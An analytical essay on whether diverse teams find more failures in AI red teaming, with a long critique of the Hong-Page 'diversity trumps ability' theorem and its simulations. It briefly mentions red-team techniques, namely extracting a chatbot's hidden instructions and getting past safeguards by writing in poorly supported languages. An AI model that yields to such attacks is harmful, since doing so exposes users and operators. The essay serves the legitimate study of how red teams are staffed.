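# Do more varied teams find more problems? What the evidence implies for AI red teams

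## What is claimed, and what a red team does

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a plan or system to find its weaknesses and fix or report them. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators pose as attackers and look for weaknesses in classified systems.

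Developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or speech on request, have since borrowed the term and broadened it. A security red team usually looks for a way into a system. An AI red team may also look for slurs, wrong drug doses or election propaganda, which ordinary users with no hostile intent may run into. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, would rather treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the older security practice, in which a red team simulates an adversary. The narrow definition calls for recruits who can imitate an attacker, while the wider one also makes room for people who can tell that an answer is insulting or medically wrong.

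Companies and researchers commonly recommend that red teams be diverse, usually on the grounds that diverse teams find more problems. That reason contains at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

### A chatbot and four testers

In its undated guide for developers, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft advises including medical experts on a team that tests, for example, a chatbot for health care providers. Suppose a company builds such a chatbot and asks four people to spend a week trying to make it fail. A pharmacist asks for a child's dose of a painkiller and gets the adult dose. A security engineer gets the chatbot to print its hidden instructions. A nurse asks a question in Tagalog, and the answer lacks a warning that the English version contains. An office worker asks how to discuss pain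 with a patient from an ethnic minority and gets an old stereotype about that group, but he sees nothing wrong with it and moves on.

Each tester logs the question and the answer, with the date and any notes, in a shared spreadsheet. At the end of the week, someone at the company reads the rows and decides which count as problems.

That last step takes judgment. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, call it a key challenge, since staff must decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, staff must write one or change what they want the model to do. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. Some cases are easy to judge. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found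 that it occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI treated this as a fault because of the risk of fraud and because the model was supposed to keep to its preset voices.

A failure is one distinct way in which the system behaves unacceptably. Twenty differently worded questions that all produce the adult dose expose one failure. Elicitation is getting the system to show a failure, as the pharmacist did by asking about the child's dose. Recognition is judging that an output is a failure, which the office worker did not do when he elicited the stereotype. A person can be good at one and poor at the other. Ahmad and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that red teamers both write prompts and evaluate the outputs.

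### Counting what a team finds

We need some more terms to compare teams. Suppose the chatbot has ten failures in all, and three people each test it alone for a day.

| Tester | Failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Second pharmacist | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |
| Security engineer | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |

Ability is how well one person does the task alone. Each pharmacist finds five failures and the engineer finds three, so each pharmacist has higher ability. A person's finding profile is their chance of finding each particular failure. For example, the first pharmacist might have a 90 per cent chance of finding the dosing failure in a day and a 1 per cent chance of extracting the hidden instructions.

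Coverage is the share of all existing failures that a team finds at least once. The two pharmacists together cover six of the ten. Overlap is the set of failures that two or more members find, and the pharmacists overlap on four. The first pharmacist and the engineer together cover eight, with no overlap, even though the engineer is a weaker tester than the second pharmacist.

This is the intuition behind most arguments for diverse teams, but the invented numbers may make it look stronger than it is. If a novice who finds only failure 1 replaces the engineer, coverage falls to five, lower than with two pharmacists, even though the novice differs from the pharmacist in training just as much as the engineer does. Difference helps when it leads to failures that the rest of the team would miss, and that also requires some minimum of ability. The table can count ten failures because the example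 is invented, but nobody has the full list of a real chatbot's failures, so its coverage can at best be estimated.

How the testers work together matters too. If the three work in separate rooms and the company merges their lists afterwards, they form a nominal group. If they sit around one screen and discuss what to try next, they form an interacting group. The shared spreadsheet lies somewhere between. Microsoft recommends it partly because testers can read each other's entries, pick up ideas and avoid duplicates. Avoiding duplicates should reduce overlap, but picking up ideas could increase it if everyone spends the afternoon on variations of the morning's best attack.

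### How developers chose their testers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of early practice. It examines six exercises on the public record, along with 104 research papers. Five of the exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisers handpicked specialists in fields such as national security, health care and law. Others recruited a crowd through paid online platforms or from people at a live event. In some exercises, language models did the attacking.

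Feffer and colleagues interpret these choices as attempts to vary the risks that testers explored. Developers either ranked the risks themselves or gave broad directions and hoped that a diverse group would search more widely. This did not always work, because testers with little time kept returning to whatever risk area quickly gave them harmful outputs, as in Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers. Risks that take more work to attack may have gone untested. Specialists pursued other risks and went into more detail. The language models were also biased, because developers trained the classifiers that scored the replies on existing datasets, which contain only certain kinds of offensive reply.

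A team's make-up seems to go along with what it finds, but it is much harder to say whether make-up explains the findings. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and visitors to the live event could complete only one task, whereas two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Specialists also had looser instructions, and some of them worked with versions of the model that had no safety guardrails. Expertise, time, instructions and access all changed together across the six cases, and the companies chose what to disclose. Feffer and colleagues found no crowd with open-ended instructions and ample resources. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell whether crowds drift towards easy targets because of who they are or because they have little time.

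In their account, both ways of choosing people have drawbacks. Handpicking experts introduces the bias of whoever does the picking, while a random sample of the public lacks time, computing power and specialist knowledge. They suggest, based on earlier research on crowdsourcing, that a mixture might help, but admit that the right balance is difficult to state.

### Three claims in one sentence

The case for diverse red teams has since become more ambitious. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance because, it said, many of the highest-risk failures require deep domain expertise, knowledge of several languages or an understanding of a region "that no single internal team can fully replicate on its own". Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and is also assembling a network of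 specialists to take part in red teaming directly. One of the laboratories, at the University of Washington, received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*. Microsoft supports its reasoning with an analogy to computer security, where independent researchers routinely report holes that vendors would have missed, but it gives no figures comparing what internal and external testers found. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that red teaming "requires diverse backgrounds and domain expertise" to cover the range of possible harms, and it doesn't test the claim either.

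The claim that diverse teams find more problems can mean any of the following:

- (a) People who search differently find different failures.
- (b) People who differ work better together.
- (c) People whom a harm affects notice it when others do not.

Claim (a) is about elicitation and coverage. Schwartz and colleagues rely on it when they say that members of the public may stumble on failures that expert testers would not think to look for, especially across cultures and languages. The claim does not require testers to interact, so a nominal group is enough to test it. The researcher has many people attack the same system separately, records which failures each one found, and compares the pooled coverage of mixed teams with that of uniform teams. Both kinds of team must have the same size, hours and average ability, or the comparison measures those instead. Studies in which several software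 testers examine one program come close to this design. A theorem that "diversity trumps ability" is a mathematical argument for something like (a), but how far it applies to real testers depends on its assumptions. A report that one diverse team found 200 problems does not test (a), because there is no uniform team to compare it with.

Claim (b) requires the group to interact. Microsoft made such a claim in January 2025, writing that only collaboration among people of diverse cultural backgrounds and expertise can produce tests suited to different political and cultural settings. The right evidence is an experiment that randomly assigns people to mixed or uniform teams and lets them talk. It also needs nominal groups for comparison, since otherwise the benefit of combining several people's lists will be mistaken for a benefit of conversation. People who argue for (b) often give reasons that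 support (a). Majumdar and colleagues insist that red teaming is a team exercise, and then explain who is best placed to notice what: engineers look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for clashes of values, and domain specialists for effects in the real world. That division of labour might be sensible, but it would also work if the four never met.

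Claim (c) is about recognising problems, so researchers can test it without anyone having to break the chatbot. They can show the same outputs to an in-group, people who belong to the social group the output is about, and an out-group, people who do not, and compare their judgements. Those judgements are hard to score when people disagree about what counts as a problem. Feffer and colleagues distinguish "consentive" risks, on which people agree, such as the leaking of private data, from "dissentive" risks, on which they do not, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers in their survey, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive risks. If in-group members flag twice as many outputs as hate speech, they may be noticing hate speech that others miss, or they may be using a broader definition of it. The counts alone don't show which, and someone still has to decide whose definition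 the company will use.

Expertise can also improve recognition, and this effect is easy to confuse with (c). The pharmacist spots the wrong dose because of her training, not because the error would hurt her. Microsoft also argued in 2025 that language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech but are less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity, where human specialists have to assess the content. A fair test of (c) would compare affected and unaffected people with the same training.

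### Two kinds of diversity

"Diverse" can refer to cognitive or demographic differences. Cognitive diversity is difference in how people represent a problem, what they know and how they search. Demographic diversity is difference in gender, ethnicity, age, nationality and the like. A pharmacist who checks doses and an engineer who looks for hidden instructions are cognitively diverse even if they are demographically alike. Two pharmacists of different sexes and nationalities who trained at the same school and work from the same checklist are demographically diverse, but may find nearly the same failures.

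Recruiters tend to list cognitive and demographic diversity together. When OpenAI sought members for a red-teaming network in 2023, its criteria included expertise in a relevant domain, diverse backgrounds, traditionally underrepresented groups and a spread of countries. Ahmad and colleagues list profession and education with gender, age, location and languages spoken as ways a team's composition might vary. Microsoft's planning guide mentions experience, demographics and expertise in a single phrase. This may be harmless or even wise as a recruiting policy, and a company can have reasons of fairness or legitimacy for it that do not depend on how many failures the team finds. But as an argument about finding failures, it assumes that demographic differences go with differences in how people search or what they know, and that those differences lead the team to failures it would otherwise miss.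 Either assumption could be false. Evidence that cognitively diverse teams achieve wider coverage therefore does not show that demographically diverse teams do, and finding no benefit from demographic diversity would not refute the claim about cognitive diversity.

The link is strongest where the demographic trait nearly guarantees the knowledge. Someone who grew up in Manila is more likely to be able to probe a chatbot in Tagalog than someone who grew up in Oslo, which matters because attackers have got past language models' safeguards by writing in languages the models handle poorly. Even here, though, the useful trait is knowing the language, and a recruiter can ask about that directly. Under (c), belonging to the group is itself supposed to make a person notice problems, so a recruiter who wants to act on (c) has to ask about group membership.

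Feffer and colleagues reached a similar view from the policy side. They found no agreement in the literature on who should do red teaming. Some writers call for more diversity, while others warn that it will not solve every problem and that people seldom define it. Feffer and colleagues advise defining it relative to the risks being tested. Their suggested questions for future red teams cover the spread of relevant demographic characteristics and, separately, of subject expertise. A developer who recorded both, along with who found what, could check whether either predicted the findings. OpenAI and Microsoft give no data of this kind with their recruiting advice.

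## The theorem that diversity trumps ability, and its critics

The best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They describe conditions under which a randomly chosen team outperforms a team of the best individual performers, and they summarize this as "diversity trumps ability". In a 2007 book, Page wrote that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the US Geological Survey has cited the work, the University of California, Los Angeles used it to support a diversity requirement, and a brief to the US Supreme Court appealed to it in favour of diversity in the armed forces.

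Hong and Page begin with an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants, who all score between 60 and 90 per cent. It can hire the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. They write that they provide conditions under which the random 20 are the better choice. If those conditions held for red teams, a company could screen out incompetent testers and choose among the rest at random.

They study cognitive diversity, which they call functional diversity. They find it plausible that race, gender, age and geography influence it, but they don't model the link. They also warn that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict, worse communication and less trust.

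### What Hong and Page assume

Hong and Page start from a finite set of candidate solutions, such as designs for a petrol engine. A value function V gives each solution a number between 0 and 1, and exactly one solution has the value 1. Every solver uses the same V.

A solver starts at some solution, looks for better ones and eventually stops. For the theorem, Hong and Page leave out how the solver searches and treat it as a function φ that takes each starting point x to a stopping point φ(x). Its ability is the average value of its stopping points, weighted by how likely each start is.

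Team members can work in relay, each starting where the last got stuck, until no member can move to another solution. Hong and Page allow other procedures, as long as a team never gets stuck while one of its members could still move.

They make four assumptions about the available types of solver:

- Intelligence: a solver never stops at a solution worse than the one it started from, and starting it again from its stopping point changes nothing.
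- Difficulty: no solver reaches the best solution from every start.
- Diversity: for every solution except the best, at least one type of solver moves away from it.
- Uniqueness: one type of solver has a higher ability than every other type.

The organisation then recruits by random draws. Each type has a fixed, positive chance of coming up on every draw, so the same type can come up many times. The organisation draws N₁ solvers for the random team. For the team of the best, it separately draws a larger pool of N solvers and keeps the N₁ with the highest ability. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are sizes N₁ and N for which the random team outperforms the team of the best. They do not prove it for any particular sizes that an organisation might have in mind, such as 20 people out of 1,000.

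### The proof, with two solvers

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 and are equally likely starting points. Dividing these values by four would put them on Hong and Page's scale. There are two types of solver.

| Start | Value of start | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Both in relay stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | a | d |
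| b | 2 | d | b | d |
| c | 3 | c | d | d |
| d | 4 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 3.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The example satisfies all four assumptions. Neither solver makes things worse, and each fails from at least one start. Solver 1 can leave a and b, and solver 2 can leave c. Solver 1 is the unique best solver.

The proof begins with the random team. Let m be the chance of drawing the rarest type. At least one type can leave any solution short of the best, so the chance that a single draw is stuck there is at most 1 − m, and the chance that all n independent draws are stuck there is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. With k solutions, the chance that the team members share any sticking point short of the best is therefore at most (k − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ, which approaches zero as the team grows. If the two types in the example are equally common and the team has ten members, this bound is 3/1,024, or about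 0.003. The exact chance of missing one of the types is 2/1,024, so the team has a probability of about 0.998 of containing both, in which case it reaches d from every start.

Hong and Page then turn to the team of the best solvers. As the pool grows, the proportion of solver 1 in it settles near the chance of drawing solver 1, so they make the pool large enough to contain at least N₁ copies of the top type. In the example, a team of ten requires a pool of at least 40, and a pool of 40 contains ten or more copies of solver 1 with probability 0.9997. The ten best solvers are then all copies of solver 1. By the intelligence assumption, a solver that starts from its own stopping point stays there, so ten copies get exactly as far as one. They average 3.75, while the random team averages almost exactly 4.

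The copies account for the whole difference. If the organisation hired the best two solvers of different types, the pair would always reach 4 and do at least as well as the ten random draws. The organisation would still be choosing by ability, with only a rule against hiring the same solver twice.

The sizes of the team and the pool matter too. A random team of two has an even chance of being two copies of the same solver, and averages 3.625, which is worse than solver 1 alone. If the pool has only 12 solvers, the best ten include both types with probability 0.98, so they do almost as well as a random ten. In this model, picking by ability gives a worse team when the pool is larger, because a larger pool has enough copies of the top scorer to fill the team. Page himself has written that the best ten out of 15 should outperform a random ten, since with so few candidates the best ten are bound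 to differ.

### The gap in the statement

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as Hong and Page wrote it, that it is trivial once repaired, and that the computer simulation they published with it does not support their conclusion.

Her counterexample has three solvers and two solutions of equal value.

| Start | Value of start | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
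|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | c | b |
| b | 2 | b | c | b |
| c | 2 | c | c | b |
| d | 3 | d | d | d |

All the formal assumptions hold, including diversity, which requires that each solution except d have at least one solver who moves away from it. But solver 2 leaves b only for c, and solver 3 leaves c only for b, so a team that starts at b can move between the two forever without reaching d. The three together do no better than solver 1 alone, so no random team can beat copies of solver 1. The theorem becomes true if no two solutions have the same value, because then every move is an improvement.

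Page replied in a 2015 letter, which Romaniega (2023) quotes in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Page objected that the counterexample breaks a condition in his book, that from any solution short of the best, some of the solvers can find one of higher value. Romaniega answers that Page worded the condition differently in the book, requiring only that no solution short of the best be a local optimum for everyone.

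Hong and Page's paper defines a local optimum in two ways, and whether the two versions differ depends on which definition is used. In their general description of the model, a solution is a local optimum for a solver if the solver considers no other solution with a higher value. By this definition b is a local optimum for all three of Thompson's solvers, since c is worth no more than b, and Page is right that her example breaks his condition. In the section with the theorem, however, a solver's local optima are the points where it stops. Solver 2 does not stop at b, so by this definition Thompson is right. Her objection holds against the theorem as Hong and Page stated it in 2004, but Page's reply describes what they evidently meant, since they say in their informal summary that some agent can always find an improvement.

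Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity. He thinks a tie-breaking rule is enough to deal with this one, since a shopper who is indifferent between an apple and an orange still gets to the cashier. Romaniega objects that such a rule would choose between b and c but never get anyone to d. Both have a point. If every solver must follow the same ranking of b and c, solvers 2 and 3 cannot both make their moves, so one of the two solutions becomes a dead end for everyone and Thompson's example no longer satisfies the diversity assumption. The example then doesn't refute the theorem, although the team still doesn't reach d.

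Romaniega also finds that Hong and Page mistakenly claim there must be a unique best solver if every solution has a different value and all starts are equally likely. Suppose the solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 6. One solver stays at 1 and 2 and moves from 3 to 6, while another moves from 1 and 2 to 3 and stays there. Both stay at 6 and average 3.75. Together they always reach 6, so no team can beat a team of the best solvers that includes both. An exact tie requires a coincidence in the values, but Romaniega points out that nobody measures ability exactly in practice, so several different people could share the top score within the margin of error.

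Hong and Page could repair these faults with a sentence or two. An organisation that found the rest of the theorem convincing would have little reason to change its mind because of them.

### Whether the repaired theorem is trivial

Thompson's more serious objection is that the repaired theorem hardly goes beyond its assumptions. Its assumptions are that the best solver sometimes fails, that any number of its copies fail in the same places, and that all the types working together always succeed. It follows directly that all the types together beat any number of copies of the best one. In her view, the random draws only hide how simple this is.

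She illustrates it with a die. Each face stands for a type of solver, and type 1 is the best. Throwing the die 50 times gives a team that almost certainly contains all six types (the chance that one is missing is less than one in a thousand). Throwing it 10,000 times gives a pool with far more than 50 type 1 solvers, so the best 50 are all type 1. The theorem in this case is that 50 solvers picked at random from six types will very probably outperform the best 50 out of 10,000 picked at random from the same six types. An employer with six applicants could not build either team, because each applicant can be hired only once.

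The theorem fits Hong and Page's own hiring problem poorly. If the 1,000 applicants were 1,000 different types, all equally likely to be drawn, a random team would need about 7,500 draws on average to include every type. A smaller team might be enough to beat the top scorer, but Hong and Page's proof gives no reason to think that 20 is enough. The team of the best would also consist entirely of clones of one applicant. Romaniega concludes that the theorem compares the single highest scorer with a group that contains enough people to outperform that scorer, rather than the top 20 with a random 20, the comparison Hong and Page had promised.

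Thompson adds that people, unlike algorithms, do not duplicate each other exactly. Ten copies of one algorithm, set to paint a house, would all paint the same wall, but ten people would divide up the walls. Romaniega makes a similar point with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan. If a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao worked on a hard problem, most people would expect the extra 99 to help, but under Hong and Page's assumptions they add nothing. The proof fails if copies can divide the work, or can improve on a first attempt when they return to it, because a big enough team of copies might then also reach the best solution.

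Hong and Page anticipated part of this in 2004. They wrote that identical top performers are an artefact of the simple version with finitely many solutions, and that in a more general version, set out in a working paper, the top performers are only similar, which would be much more realistic. According to Romaniega, though, Hong and Page assume this similarity too, by requiring that the best solvers search in ways close to that of the very best one. Page has presented the similarity as a fact about people. He writes that the best problem solvers probably think alike and therefore get stuck in the same places, and that this explains why diversity wins. This is an empirical claim, and a theorem that assumes it can't establish it, though it may well be true in some occupations. Two pharmacists with the same training, for example, probably do check a chatbot for similar errors.

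Kuehn attributes Thompson's objections to a lack of appreciation for how social scientists use mathematics. Economists often build models in which the conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, and this can be useful if it draws attention to an overlooked mechanism. Conor Mayo-Wilson takes a moderate position of this kind, while admitting that Hong and Page's model has several idiosyncratic features. He notes that many people infer from examples like relay races, where a coach should pick the fastest runners, that the best team always consists of the best individuals. In Hong and Page's model it does not, so the principle is not true by definition.

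The charge of triviality is correct, and it is compatible with Mayo-Wilson's defence. One odd case can refute a principle that is supposed to always hold, and the two-solver example is such a case. But a company cannot learn from this example how often real teams resemble it.

### The simulation and the word "diversity"

Hong and Page also ran a simulation that used simple rules to search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Ten rules picked at random did better as a group than the ten best rules.

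Thompson replies that the theorem cannot explain this result, because the simulation breaks the theorem's assumptions. Each rule looks at most 20 places ahead. Unless the highest number lies within 20 places after the second highest, every rule gets stuck at the second highest, which violates the diversity assumption. With 2,000 places, the assumption fails about 99 per cent of the time. The objection is correct, and it matters because Hong and Page introduce the theorem to explain the logic behind the simulation.

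She also doubts that diversity explains why the random group won. Computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can improve a search. Thompson repeated the simulation with groups of ten rules that were as different from each other as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, and she remarks that one might as well conclude that randomness trumps diversity. Kuehn, who rejects most of her article, thinks her discussion of randomisation has considerable value. Daniel Singer disagreed with Thompson in his 2019 paper *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Their disagreement is about the simulation, so its outcome does not affect whether the theorem is trivial.

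Finally, Thompson objects to the labels. The simulation measures the diversity of two rules by how much their numbers differ. She suggests that if the same quantity were called hostility, the simulation would show that an employer should hire people who dislike each other. This is a fair warning about moving from a formula to advice, but it is weaker than her other points. Hong and Page chose the word "diverse" because rules with different numbers look in different places. That is a reasonable meaning of diverse search, and "hostility" would not fit the model in the same way.

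Page continued to present the result after this exchange. In a set of slides, Page (2021) contrasts an "alpha group" of people with IQ-like scores between 132 and 140 with a diverse group whose scores are mostly lower, and reports that the diverse group almost always wins by a substantial margin. The slides require all the solvers to be smart, by which he means that they can list their local optima. Romaniega objected to this condition, which also appears in Page's book, because a solver that goes to the worst possible solution from every start would meet it, since its list of stopping points is very short. The 2004 paper rules out such solvers with its intelligence assumption, but someone who knows only the popular version might think that a diverse team needs much less competence than it does.

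### A theorem for the opposite conclusion

Romaniega proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem to try to show how much depends on the choice of assumptions. He drops the clones and lets team members disagree. If one member moves the team from one solution to another and the next moves it straight back, the team stops there.

He then compares two groups. In the ability group, nobody ever makes a solution worse. From some starting points every member immediately knows the best solution, and from each of the others exactly one member can make progress. Members of the diversity group can between them get from almost any solution to every better one, but one member mistakenly moves from one particular solution to a worse one. The ability group reaches the best solution with probability one. The diversity group sometimes gets stuck in a disagreement over the mistake and stops before reaching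 the best solution, so its average is lower.

This theorem is as artificial as the one it answers. The ability group wins because Romaniega assumes that its members are infallible and that someone in the diversity group is not. The result also depends on the rule about disagreement. If the diversity group could continue after a reversal, it would eventually reach the best solution, because someone can always move there directly from the worse one. Romaniega uses the theorem to argue that anyone who accepts the Hong–Page framework as a guide to real institutions has to explain why Hong and Page's assumptions are more plausible than his. He does not claim that his theorem has any social content. His argument is a good one against Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who bases part of her case for democracy on the original theorem, and against anyone who would use that theorem alone to decide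 how to staff a team.

Romaniega overstates his case in one example with three solvers, where he says that a team without the best solver cannot outperform that solver. Put on a scale from 1 to 4, the solutions in his example are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best solver moves from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and averages 3. One weaker solver moves only from 2 to 3, the other moves only from 1 to 2, and each averages 2.75. Working in relay, these two get from 1 to 2 and then to 3, and average 3.25. They never reach 4 unless they start there, which may be what he has in mind, but by Hong and Page's measure of performance they beat the best solver without any help from clones. The best pair is still the top solver and the one who moves from 2 to 3, who together always reach 4.

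Romaniega also criticises the "diversity prediction theorem", which people often cite together with this one. According to that theorem, the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, which Page calls diversity. The equation is correct, but more diversity does not necessarily reduce the error, because spreading out the guesses usually changes the members' errors as well. Suppose the true value is 10. If two people guess 8 and 12, their average is exactly right. If they guess 8 and 20, the variance rises from 4 to 36, and the squared error of the average rises from 0 to 16. The theorem is also about averaging numbers. It might apply to a panel that rates how severe a failure is, but a red team does not average its findings.

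Geller and Misiurewicz (2023), in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, consider the clones the main deficiency of the Hong–Page model, since a high-ability team made of clones cannot be diverse, and they build a model without them. Each person has a certain strength in each of n skills. Only some of the skills work on any given problem, and fewer work on difficult problems than on easy ones. A team fails only if every member fails with every skill that could work, and Geller and Misiurewicz assume that these failures are independent.

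In one of their examples there are 20 skills and teams of two. Suppose both members have a 50 per cent chance of success with each of the same two skills. On the hardest problems, which only one skill can solve, this team succeeds 7.5 per cent of the time. If the members are equally strong but in different skills, the team succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If they have different skills but only a 40 per cent chance of success with each, it succeeds 8 per cent of the time, so the weaker but more varied team still beats the stronger uniform one. On the easiest problems, which any skill can solve, the stronger uniform team succeeds 94 per cent of the time and the weaker varied team 87 per cent. Ability and diversity both help in this model, and which matters more depends on how hard the problem is and how much ability the team gives up for diversity.

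### One best answer or many failures

Even if the theorem were flawless, it would describe a different task from red teaming. Hong and Page's teams search for one best solution and discard the others they find along the way, whereas a red team collects many distinct failures and keeps them all.

In the example with two solvers, suppose a, b, c and d are four chatbot failures in increasing order of severity. If the solvers work in relay, they always end at d, which is a perfect score by Hong and Page's measure, but the team logs only one of the four failures. If they work separately from every starting point and the company merges their lists, solver 1 contributes c and d and solver 2 contributes a, b and d, so the team finds all four. Solver 2 finds more distinct failures than solver 1, despite having much lower ability as the theorem defines it. So which solver ranks higher and how the two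 can best work together both depend on what the team is supposed to produce.

Hong and Page's solvers also agree on the value of every solution and never fail to notice an improvement. In a red team, that would mean everyone recognises every failure, but the office worker saw nothing wrong with a stereotype. The theorem therefore has no bearing on the claim that people affected by a harm notice it when others do not. Testers are also never exact copies of each other. The second pharmacist in the earlier example had nearly the same finding profile as the first, but still found one failure that the first had missed. Automated attackers come closer to being copies, but a language model whose output is partly random will produce different attacks each time it runs.

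The model fits better when a red team is looking for one thing, such as the most dangerous way around a chatbot's safeguards. Testers who are stuck may benefit from a colleague who starts where they left off and tries something they would not have thought of. But Hong and Page's theorem guarantees success only if, at every dead end, someone in the pool knows a way forward. A company can't check that before testing starts, and if the testers get no further, it won't know whether the safeguards are sound or it hired the wrong people.

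## Computer simulations of diverse and expert teams

Hong and Page's computer simulation scores particular teams, which their theorem does not do. Grim and colleagues treat the simulation, rather than the theorem, as the main support for "diversity trumps ability". Several researchers have rerun the simulation with different assumptions, and in many versions the team of the best performers beats the diverse team.

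### A search around a ring

Hong and Page place 2,000 positions in a ring, each standing for a possible solution, and give each one an independent random value between 0 and 100. An agent is a program with an ordered list of three different clockwise jump lengths, each between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. The agent checks the position one jump of the first length ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries the second length, the third, the first again and so on, and stops once none of the three leads to a higher value. An agent's score is the average value it ends on, over all 2,000 starting positions.

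A group searches in relay, as in the theorem, and goes round again until no member can find a higher value.

Hong and Page illustrate the jumps with an agent whose list is (1, 4, 11), starting at position 194 on a smaller ring of 200 positions. The table below adds invented values and a second agent, whose list is (3, 7, 12), to their example. The value of each position is in brackets.

| Agent | Starts at | Looks at | Stops at |
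|---|---|---|---|
| First | 194 (40) | 195 (25), 198 (62, moves), 9 (71, moves), 10 (30), 13 (55), 20 (68) | 9 (71) |
| Second | 9 (71) | 12 (50), 16 (88, moves), 28 (19), 19 (45), 23 (81) | 16 (88) |
| First | 16 (88) | 17 (12), 20 (68), 27 (93, moves), 28 (19), 31 (77), 38 (60) | 27 (93) |
| Second | 27 (93) | 30 (34), 34 (85), 39 (52) | 27 (93) |

The first agent alone would have ended on 71, but the pair reaches 93. A copy of the first agent, or an agent with the same three lengths in another order, would have added nothing, because from position 9 it would have looked at 10, 13 and 20 again.

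### The published scores

Hong and Page compared the agents with the highest individual scores with agents drawn at random, and averaged the group results over 50 trials.

| Group size and longest jump | Best agents | Random agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
| 20 agents, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
| 10 agents, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

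Random groups' advantage over groups of the best agents is small but consistent. When Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 new rings, the random agents averaged 94.82 and the best agents 92.53. The random group won on 97.6 per cent of the rings.

The agents hardly differ in ability, however. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 alone and reached 93.2 together, while ten random agents averaged 85.6 alone and reached 94.7 together. The random group therefore had to make up for a gap of only 1.5 points in average ability. The applicants' scores in Hong and Page's hiring example span a range ten times as wide as the agents' scores, so a random team of applicants might have to make up for a much larger gap.

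The best agents lose because their lists are so alike. On one ring that Grim and colleagues examined, all nine top agents could jump by 4 and by 12, and their lists contained only five different lengths. Nine random lists contain about eleven of the twelve lengths on average. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, point out that ten random agents have all twelve lengths between them nearly half the time, so the group can check every position within reach. They also say that such a group lacks more than two lengths 13 per cent of the time. By direct calculation, 13 per cent is the chance that it lacks two or more, and the chance that it lacks more than two is only about 1 per cent. This correction strengthens their point.

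Exhaustive search can't be the whole explanation, though. When jumps can be up to 20 long, ten random agents together have only about 16 of the 20 lengths on average, yet their lead is larger.

### Diversity or randomness

Thompson's argument that randomness explains the result relies on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. That measure compares two agents' lists place by place, so agents with the lists (5, 6, 9), (6, 9, 5) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different. But all three get stuck at the same positions, so a team of them gets no further than whichever goes first.

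The number of different lengths among a group's members is a better measure for this purpose. Grim and colleagues call this coverage, although it counts ways of searching, not failures found. In their tests, groups built to contain as many lengths as possible did significantly better than random groups. Singer, one of those colleagues, also showed in his own 2019 paper that diverse groups beat random groups when diversity is measured in certain ways.

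Singer is right on this point and Thompson is wrong, but Singer's result also weakens the case for hiring at random. Ten random agents lack at least one of the twelve lengths more than half the time, while four well-chosen agents can have all twelve between them. Random selection does well on the ring because it usually produces variety. A company that knew how its applicants searched could choose for variety directly.

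### Smoother rings, where past success carries over

Grim and colleagues also question what "best" means on a random ring. They looked at the lists of the nine top agents on each of 100 random rings and found that each length appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of the lists; chance alone would give 25 per cent. No length was generally useful, and an agent that did best on one ring had no advantage on the next. They suggest calling such agents the luckiest rather than the best. In their view, an expert should also do well on new questions in the same field.

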